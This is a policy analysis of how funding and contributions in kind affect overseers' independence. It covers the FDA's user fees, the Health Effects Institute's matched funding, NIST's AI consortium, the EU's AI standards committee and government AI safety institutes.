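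Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates were very imprecise because these events are rare. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large.

FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. They reported errors in the data and said they found no significant link when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the analysis, and still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

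*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and a different group of colleagues, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among these drugs. One reason may be that deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review, when reviewers are settling what doctors need to know about a drug's risks. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts that it consults on difficult decisions, suggests this.

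Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review, so risky drugs are more likely to reach the deadline whether or not anybody rushes. This probably accounts for some of the pattern. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and those were presumably difficult cases too. The evidence that deadlines sometimes harm safety is fairly good, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

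Faster review could have saved many lives on balance even if a hard deadline caused some avoidable mistakes. Philipson and colleagues estimated the value of getting all drugs sooner, while Carpenter and colleagues studied which approvals went wrong.

### Money, deadlines and negotiation

These studies provide little evidence on whether drug companies' money biases the FDA. Congress could impose the same deadlines on a fully taxpayer-funded agency, and its reviewers would be just as rushed. Congress could also let companies pay for reviews and set no deadlines.

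The extra money seems to have helped mainly by paying for staff. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that the number of reviewers mattered more to approval times than whether fees or taxes paid them. If so, Congress could have achieved much of the improvement by funding more reviewers from taxes. Deadlines may also have helped, but the 180-day limit from 1962 had achieved little without enough staff to meet it.

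A direct test for bias would compare applications for which companies paid a fee with similar ones for which they did not. Many exempt applications are for rare-disease drugs, which the FDA often has to judge on smaller trials, so they don't provide a good comparison. Pooling the fees makes the test even harder, because a reviewer's salary comes from the same fund whether or not the applicant has paid.

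The influence of the negotiations is even harder to measure. The FDA might become more accommodating towards companies because it needs their agreement every five years, and this would affect every application at once. There are some signs that its standards have loosened. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) reports that at least two main clinical trials supported 81% of new drugs approved from 1995 to 1997, but only 53% of those approved from 2015 to 2017. User fees are only one possible cause. Over the same period, companies developed more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, and Congress created new ways to approve promising drugs on less evidence. Many patient groups also wanted faster access.

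Some features of the system help limit bias. The FDA decides who reviews each application, and it publishes its scientific reviews of the drugs it approves. In 2025 it also began publishing its rejection letters, which it had long kept confidential. The agency's staff have their own reason to be careful, because a drug that kills patients brings hearings in Congress and years of bad publicity. Delaying a good drug also causes deaths, but the victims are much harder to identify.

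### Regulators that depend more on fees

Several other countries rely on industry even more. Demasi (2022), in the *BMJ* article *From FDA to MHRA*, compared the share of regulators' budgets that came from industry:

| Regulator | Industry share |
|---|---|
| Therapeutic Goods Administration (Australia) | 96% |
| European Medicines Agency | 89% |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (UK) | 86% |
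| FDA, human drugs only | 65% |

The FDA's figure is lower than the 70% for 2025 because it is from an earlier year. These shares don't show which regulator is most lenient, since the agencies also differ in their laws, staffing and openness.

It also matters who chooses the regulator, as the European system shows. The European Medicines Agency handles most innovative drugs, and its committees pick the national experts who lead each assessment. For many other drugs, a company that wants to sell in several EU countries can choose which national regulator leads the assessment. That regulator earns a fee, so national agencies have a reason to compete for applications. They may compete by being quicker or more helpful, but a company could also favour a regulator it expects to be lenient, much as bond issuers shop for ratings.

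### The renewal due in 2027

The current US agreement expires on 30 September 2027. In May 2026 the FDA told patient and consumer groups that its negotiations with industry had ended (FDA 2026). In August it published the proposed commitment letter for 2028 to 2032, and the public could comment until 16 October. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

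The proposal keeps the existing review timelines, which MichBio, a Michigan industry association, welcomes in *PDUFA VIII*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes one change that would relax them slightly. If an inspection finds problems at a factory, the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months, while the company responds. This might prevent some rushed decisions, but it would not help reviewers who needed more time to study a drug's side effects.

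An outside body would also assess how the FDA handles first-time reviews, with the stated aim of reducing avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions. These are the FDA failures that cost companies the most, but patients might care at least as much about mistaken approvals. According to the FDA (2026), consumer groups at an April meeting raised concerns about public health outcomes and asked for independent researchers to have access to data.

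Congress would have to pass the fee changes. Companies would pay half the application fee if they ran at least one early trial in the United States, and only US-based companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. If a drug had been exempt from the application fee because it treated a rare disease, the company would pay half the full fee when it first sought approval to use the drug for a more common disease.

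After November's midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA would have to rely on public money and its reserve of unspent fees, which was enough for about 11 and a half weeks at the end of September 2025.

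## The Health Effects Institute: half government money, half industry money

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that funds research on air pollution, aims for equal government and industry funding. Since 1980 it has typically received half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from companies that make vehicles and engines. By contrast, Congress sets a minimum for public spending on the FDA's drug reviews, but companies' fees have grown far above it.

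In 1977, when vehicle makers were on bad terms with the EPA, Congress required them to test the health effects of their emissions. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding. Greenbaum, who was HEI's president when he wrote the paper, writes that the EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives wanted research that both sides could trust. They launched HEI in 1980, with the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox as its chairman.

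### Who pays and who decides

The industry's half comes from many companies. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) counted 24 manufacturers, and the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* lists 19. The accounts give the industry's total, $5.25 million in the year to June 2025, but not what each company paid. If the manufacturers split that sum equally, each would provide about 2% of HEI's income. If they paid in proportion to sales, a company with a sixth of the market would provide about 7%. Either way, one company that disliked a study could do little damage by leaving, unless others followed.

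The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of HEI's board, so a candidate who obviously favoured one side would need the other side's consent. None of the board members in the 2025 report worked for the EPA or a vehicle maker. The chairman, Richard Meserve, once headed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors to approve the members. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition and oversees them. The Review Committee evaluates the results and, according to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, has no part in selecting or overseeing the studies. Scientists who had chosen a project and supervised it for years would find it awkward to call it a failure. In 2025 the two committees had 20 members, all from universities, and none sat on both. HEI spent about $400,000 on reviewing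 studies that year, about a twelfth of the $4.8 million it spent on the studies themselves.

HEI publishes every result, along with a commentary by the Review Committee. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report of all the analyses they performed, including those that found nothing. These rules prevent sponsors from suppressing unwelcome studies and researchers from reporting only the most striking numbers. HEI has also published corrections. In 2002, scientists at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in the statistical model behind most studies of daily pollution and deaths. HEI then published *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003).

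HEI takes no position on policy. Its board worried that if HEI backed a rule, people would read its later findings as a defence of that rule.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project began in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. The EPA relied partly on two long-term studies of adults. The Harvard Six Cities study tracked 8,111 people and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study covered 552,138 people in 154 cities. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted than in the least polluted.

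Industry groups and some members of Congress wanted to see the data. Critics suspected that the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, and some argued that the public had a right to any data that federal money had paid for. But the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The EPA also had reason to want an outside check, since critics could attack its limits as long as nobody else could examine the evidence. It urged Harvard and the Cancer Society to let other analysts use the data. Both institutions then asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered full access.

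The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose people for the reanalysis. The board appointed a panel of nine experts, excluding anyone who had worked on either study. It did not automatically exclude scientists who had spoken publicly about the new limits, but considered what they had said and how. Thirteen research teams from the United States, Canada and Europe applied. The panel checked whether applicants had close ties to the original researchers, had worked for one side in the dispute, or had helped write the EPA's own review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

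Krewski's team worked with the confidential data in a secure computing facility and had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original researchers answered technical questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the analysis. A separate group of auditors compared a sample of the data with the original records.

The auditors found a few errors, none of which mattered much. Using the original methods, Krewski's team calculated a 28% difference in death rates for the Six Cities study, compared with Harvard's 26%, and 18% for the Cancer Society study, compared with the original 17%. The team could not audit the Cancer Society's pollution measurements, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

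Then the team tested whether other reasonable methods would change the result. Adding information on exercise, marital status and lung function made little difference. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened but did not disappear when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. It also weakened when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel. The link tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind could establish cause and effect.

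The reanalysis largely settled whether the original researchers had done their calculations properly. Both sides had helped set the questions before the results were known. HEI held a workshop for 75 people, including critics of the studies, took advice from a board that included industry and government experts, and presented the analysis plan for public comment. The EPA's main evidence held up, but companies could cite the sulfur dioxide results to argue that fine particles might not be the only pollutant responsible.

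Not everyone accepted the reanalysis. Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*, an opinion piece, objects that the Cancer Society had sent 70,000 volunteers to question their friends, family and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. A reanalysis cannot fix that problem. But the piece takes some of its evidence from the reanalysis, so even a hostile critic found HEI's figures usable.

Vehicle makers had paid for part of a project that strengthened the case for regulating their products, so their funding evidently did not determine the result. It is harder to tell whether the equal split between government and industry money was the reason, because HEI had also kept the funders out of the choice of analysts, arranged a separate review and committed to publishing whatever the team found.

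### Evidence from drug trials

Medical research offers a comparison, because companies pay for many trials of their own products. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*).

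| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Reported favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Drew conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

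If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too limited to support a conclusion.

Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), so poor methods did not explain the gap. A sponsor can still influence the result by choosing a weak rival treatment for comparison or an outcome on which its drug is likely to do well. A reviewer who checks only whether a study followed good methods could miss that influence. Companies may also run trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce some of the gap without any bias.

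The review compares industry-sponsored studies with studies funded by other sources, and counts partly industry-funded studies as industry-sponsored. It therefore can't show what happens when a company pays half. Two other studies treat mixed funding as a separate group.

*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) examined 370 trials and reported that researchers recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with only nonprofit funding, 35% of those with mixed funding and 51% of those with only for-profit funding. The rate for mixed funding was close to the midpoint of the other two, as one would expect if half as much industry funding produced half as much bias.

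*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found a different pattern in 509 trials from three leading medical journals. Trials with mixed funding reported almost the same benefit from new treatments as trials with only nonprofit funding. The average odds ratio, where 1 means the new treatment made no difference, was 1.34 with mixed funding, 1.32 with only nonprofit funding and 1.92 with only for-profit funding.

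But the groups differed in how often they tested drugs, which were the subject of 80% of the for-profit trials, 56% of the mixed ones and 38% of the nonprofit ones. In drug trials alone, the odds ratios were 2.41, 1.63 and 1.36, which puts mixed funding back in between. The gap came mainly from trials that measured indirect signs of health, such as laboratory results. Funding made no clear difference in drug trials that measured outcomes such as death or stroke.

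These figures are mildly encouraging about mixed funding, but they are weak evidence about an equal match. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado counted a trial as mixed whatever the proportions, so a company might have paid 5% or 95% of the cost. A company may also have designed the trial or kept control of the data, which HEI's sponsors cannot do. Funding was also not assigned at random, and a university and a company that share the cost of a trial have probably chosen a different question from one the company would pay for alone. To isolate the effect of matching, researchers would have to compare similar studies done under the same rules but with different shares of industry money.

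### Slow answers and shared questions

HEI is slow. Harvard asked for the reanalysis in April 1997, and the report came out in July 2000, three years after the EPA had set its limits but in time for the agency's next review. Some other projects have taken longer, such as a study of deaths during the COVID-19 lockdowns of early 2020, which HEI published in March 2025. The equal match probably causes little of this delay, since grant competitions, long studies and careful reviews all take time. But an AI evaluator that copied the whole process would often report on models that their developers had already replaced.

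Sponsors also influence which questions HEI studies. Every five years, it writes a research plan after consulting the EPA, industry, scientists and other groups. Greenbaum describes the plan as "responding to the needs" of sponsors and other interested parties, but rules out letting sponsors select, oversee or review studies. With two opposed funders, each can press for questions the other would rather avoid. Joint funding offers less protection when both funders would prefer not to know something, such as whether a rule they had negotiated with each other was failing. Outside money can help in such cases. Foundations and the World Bank, for example, support HEI's work on air pollution in other countries.

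HEI also has an easier task than a body that assesses individual companies. It studies pollutants that every manufacturer's engines emit, so an unwelcome finding affects the whole industry, and helping to fund the research doesn't put any company at a disadvantage to its rivals. If an evaluator reported that one developer's AI model was more dangerous than the others, that developer would have a much stronger reason to stop funding the evaluator.

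### When one funder pays less

HEI has no power to tax anyone, so it depends on both sides continuing to pay. Its accounts for the years to June 2024 and June 2025 show a sharp change in the EPA's contribution:

| Source of income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
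| Industry | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Other | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA's total payments to HEI rose because it paid much more for separate research on oil and gas production, but its grants for the main programme fell by 48%. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) describes an earlier award of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, under which those grants were worth about $5 million a year. If all the industry money went to the main programme, the EPA's share of its joint funding with industry fell from 45% to 30%. Some of the drop may be due to timing, since one five-year research plan was ending and another beginning. HEI covered its overall deficit from its reserves, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years.

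The EPA's own budget was also uncertain. The Trump administration proposed cutting it by 54.4% for 2026, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025). Congress appears to have rejected most of that cut, since figures from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) imply a 2026 budget of about $8.9 billion. In June 2026 the committee proposed a 20% cut for 2027. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that the EPA has also broken up its Office of Research and Development, which the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists as a funder. HEI's money comes from a mix of grants, contracts and contributions, so these changes don't translate directly into a particular cut to its funding. It was still publishing new studies in 2026.

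HEI describes its funding as "typically" balanced, which leaves it free to keep the industry's money when the EPA pays less. A strict matching rule would not allow that. If G is the government's contribution and I is what industry offers, the most a strictly matched body can spend is

budget = 2 × the smaller of G and I

On the 2025 figures, a strict match would have limited the main programme to $4.4 million from the two funders, instead of as much as $7.5 million. The looser practice kept more research going, but it let the industry's share rise to 70% as the government reduced its funding. Any matched fund for AI evaluation would face the same choice. A strict rule also gives each funder extra leverage, because the budget loses two dollars for every dollar the smaller contributor withdraws.

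## NIST consortia and standards committees: influence through staff and contributions in kind

At the Health Effects Institute, government and industry can match each other's contributions because both pay in money. When companies lend an overseer experts, computing power or meeting rooms, there is often no sum to match or cap. Much of the work on AI standards depends on this kind of help, both at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act.

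### Why voluntary standards matter

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, studies how to measure things reliably and publishes technical standards and guidance. It can't fine an AI developer for ignoring its advice, but legislators often refer to its documents instead of writing technical rules. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially complied with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Federal agencies must follow NIST's encryption standards, so companies that sell software to the government build those standards into their products.

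Standards also limit what an independent auditor can achieve. If a standard requires only that a developer has some process for testing its models, an honest auditor has to pass a developer whose process is poor. A company can therefore benefit from helping to write a weak standard even if its auditor is strict.

### What consortium members contributed

In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium linked to its new AI Safety Institute and help develop ways to measure whether AI systems were safe and trustworthy. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium started work that year with over 200 members and grew to about 280. Members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's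 *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

Members normally had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The law lets the laboratory accept money, staff, services and property from its partner, and provide all of these except money in return. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* gives the members' fee as $1,000 a year. If all 280 members had paid it, NIST would have received $280,000 a year, or about 0.02% of its $1.16 billion base budget for 2024.

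The contributions in kind could be worth far more. In its Federal Register notice *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked for expertise in areas such as AI safety, fairness and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also asked for AI models, data and products, infrastructure for joint projects, and space to host researchers and conferences. Neither the notice nor the law on research agreements limits how much one member could contribute, or how much of the total could come from AI developers. NIST accepted members "first come, first served" from those who sent complete letters, a method that does not balance companies against other members.

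NIST kept formal control of the agenda. Its notice listed nine tasks, from guidance on red-teaming to tools for authenticating digital content, and tied them to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Members would mostly have influenced details, such as which tests a guideline recommended or which practices it treated as normal.

It is hard to know whether companies influenced NIST's AI guidance through the consortium. NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent", but by May 2026 it had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Outsiders therefore can't tell which passages of the guidance NIST published in those years, if any, came from a company's staff. There is no public evidence that companies weakened the guidance, but there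 is no good way to look for it without the records.

### Why a cap on cash would not help

Suppose NIST barred any member from providing more than 1% of the consortium's income. If 280 members paid equal fees, each would provide 0.36%, so all would comply. If one company then lent NIST two engineers who each cost it $400,000 a year, its contribution would be worth about 800 times the fee, but its share of the cash would not change.

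NIST could assign a dollar value to in-kind contributions and cap the total. This would work fairly well for computing power, which has a market price, but badly for people's time, because an engineer who spends two weeks writing a first draft may influence a standard more than one who spends a year commenting on it. A strict cap could also deprive NIST of things it can't easily buy, such as access to an unreleased model.

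The engineers can cause a problem even when they are honest, because many will sincerely believe that their employer's way of doing things is sensible. The auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment similarly leaned towards whichever side had supposedly hired them.

### A private foundation for NIST

Some members of Congress want NIST to benefit from more private money as well. Their bill, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, would set up the Foundation for Standards and Metrology, a nonprofit outside the government that could raise and manage its own funds. It could pay for research and facilities, and for fellowships and grants to people who work with NIST. The House Science Committee approved the bill in 2024, after Congress had cut NIST's base budget by 8%, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. Supporters reintroduced it in both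 chambers in 2025.

An unpaid board of 11 voting members, drawn from universities, companies, standards bodies and other groups, would run the foundation. NIST's director would sit on the board without a vote. A summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 also lists conflict-of-interest rules and reporting requirements. IFP, a think tank that supports the foundation, urged Congress to ensure that safeguards against conflicts of interest with donors were effective. In an endorsement published by the House Science Committee Democrats, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said it expected the board itself to set those safeguards.

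A funding cap would suit the foundation much better than the consortium, because the foundation's donations are money. Congress could limit what the foundation takes from each donor and from AI developers as a group. Even with a cap, Congress would be relying on donations, whereas its reform of accounting standards replaced companies' donations with a compulsory levy. AI companies could choose which NIST projects to support and stop giving if they disliked the results.

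### Influence from government

The government made the clearest change to the consortium's agenda. In June 2025 the Trump administration changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which also tests developers' models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the consortium became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a new scope that FedScoop traces to the administration's AI Action Plan. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" that August in six groups. One group deals with chemical and biological security, and another writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes on to private standards bodies.

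By October 2026, NIST no longer listed safety, fairness or red-teaming among the kinds of expertise it wanted from members. The list still included testing, and now also included security vulnerabilities. NIST had also begun calling AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

NIST lets consortium members publish a fixed statement about their involvement and share its announcements, but asks them to submit opinion pieces for clearance. The rule stops companies from presenting membership as an official endorsement of their products. It also makes it harder for a nonprofit member to complain publicly that a company is weakening a guideline.

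An older case shows how a government agency can use its expertise to influence a standard secretly. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, had promoted it. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the standard could have kept a secret key for predicting its output and thus breaking encryption that relied on it. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had written the standard and pushed it through. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it. A cap on industry funding would not have prevented this. Outsiders could spot the weakness because NIST had published the full method.

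### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but if the Commission approves it and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The wording of the standards matters even more because most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance.

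Standards committee participants normally pay their own travel and hotel costs, and their employers pay their salaries. Participants join through a national standards body, which may charge a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. Companies also help with meetings, as when Microsoft co-hosted one at its Dublin office in February 2024 and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November.

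CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people involved. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) also gives figures for some of the national committees that decide how their countries vote:

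| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | Over half | 18% | 4% |
| UK | 89 | Over half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

The count for JTC 21 is incomplete, since the Commission reported more than 200 experts. Outsiders don't know which clients the consultants represent, so some may not have worked for industry.

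In January 2025 the European Commission told the campaigners that industry still provided the majority of participants. But in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a 2025 survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a private platform, and some of the independents may be consultants with corporate clients. The survey and the campaigners' count may also have covered different people. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics.

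Who drafts a standard may matter more than how many people take part. An official involved in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Drafting often starts with no text and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can supply the first draft. Another expert described hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then learning that they all had the same line manager.

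The Commission's main defence is that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how AI systems work, and companies have that expertise. Companies will also be the main users of the specifications. The Commission also rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would bar AI providers from taking part.

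This is a good argument for including companies, but not for giving them a majority or keeping their employees' affiliations secret. An engineer from an AI company can explain which tests are feasible without deciding how much risk the public should accept.

The best-documented attempt to influence the content of the standards concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an anonymous expert who worked on both committees, large US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. It deals mainly with risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 decided to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for this purpose.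 The push failed, but the dispute held up that part of the work for more than a year.

There is no comparable evidence that companies have succeeded in weakening the text of an AI standard. They may have done so without outsiders knowing, since JTC 21's minutes and working drafts are confidential. Or the other experts and the Commission's reviews may have stopped them.

### Balance rules, paid places and open comment

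The American National Standards Institute, which accredits private standards bodies in the United States, has a balance rule that limits seats instead of money. It has traditionally expected that no single interest group will hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing safety standards, or a majority on other committees. By the campaigners' count, corporations alone had 38% of the identified members of JTC 21, so they would have exceeded the one-third limit even without the consultancies.

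Such a rule would need to apply to the national committees, because national delegations cast the votes. It would also need to classify consultants by who pays them, or companies could get around it by hiring more consultants. Even then, a balanced committee could approve a text that a few company employees had drafted.

The EU already pays for some participants from outside large companies. Four organisations, representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, together receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, including AI. The money has helped some of them gain important roles. The small-business group leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for standards on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' representative leads the task group on inclusiveness. But the four have no vote, and they have no automatic right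 to join the international committees where some of the drafts originate. The environmental group mostly monitors the AI work.

Open comment requires less of participants. JTC 21's drafts must go through a public enquiry before the final vote. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any interested party in a member country can comment, even without joining a national standards body. NIST also asks for comments on many of its drafts. In November 2026 it gave the public 90 days to respond to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability people gain from using AI.

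However, comments come after the drafters have settled a document's structure, and companies can send more of them than anyone else. Comments are most useful when the standards body has to publish each one with the commenter's employer and a reply. Readers can then see who asked to drop a requirement and whether the drafters agreed.

Europeans still disagree about how much of the drafting process to publish. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, asking for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In her decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies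 for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). If JTC 21 published successive drafts and the source of each proposed change, researchers could test whether companies' proposals had weakened the standards.

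## Government AI safety institutes, and offices funded by a levy on developers

Taxes pay for the main government bodies that test frontier models, so no AI developer can cut their income or replace them with a friendlier assessor. But the British and American institutes need developers to give them access to models before release. They also depend on politicians, who may want their own country's AI companies to do well. A levy on developers can make an overseer less dependent on yearly budget votes, and New York has passed one that takes effect in January 2027.

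### Three public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart is a unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the other two, enforces a law.

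| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Taxes, plus outside money for research grants | Taxes, through yearly votes in Congress | The EU budget |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million to $15 million | No separate agency budget |
| Can it demand access to a model? | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Can a developer be fined for refusing? | No | No | Yes, by the Commission |

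The British figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $11 million, and IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. The body that inspects American accounting firms has a budget 24 times the highest of these figures.

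A small budget makes outside help more attractive. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help government agencies judge how risky a model is. Meta, a developer whose models such a test might cover, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Whoever writes a test decides which dangers it measures, though Meta's stake doesn't make this test bad, and outsiders can examine a published benchmark.

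The AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse, up to a maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main way for a developer to avoid this is to keep its model out of Europe, but it then loses customers.

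### Access that a developer can refuse

AISI and CAISI need developers' permission to test unreleased models, which gives developers some of the leverage that a paying client has. Even a well-funded institute would have little to publish without models to test, and its best staff might leave.

A developer could punish an institute without refusing it access outright. It could provide the model a week before release instead of a month, limit the number of questions testers may ask, or withhold the version without safeguards, which testers need to learn what the model could do in the wrong hands. The developer could give a commercial or security reason for any of these, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was punishing the institute or just had a busy launch schedule.

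The American government has tried to formalise early access to models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework within 60 days for testing frontier models before release. Developers have up to 30 days before a model's public release to submit it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance.

Reports differ on how much say the developers had in the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes a meeting on 4 August at which Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed "the current draft". But a White House official told Semafor that the work was finished on time, by 1 August, and Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. *White House finalizes voluntary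 AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) also reports that the White House called the framework final on 3 August.

If Semafor is right, the companies did not write the text. They probably still influenced it, because Semafor expected the framework to mirror tests the government was already running on their models, and because officials knew that a developer could stay out if it disliked the terms.

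The public has not seen the framework or its testing metrics. The administration later refused to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

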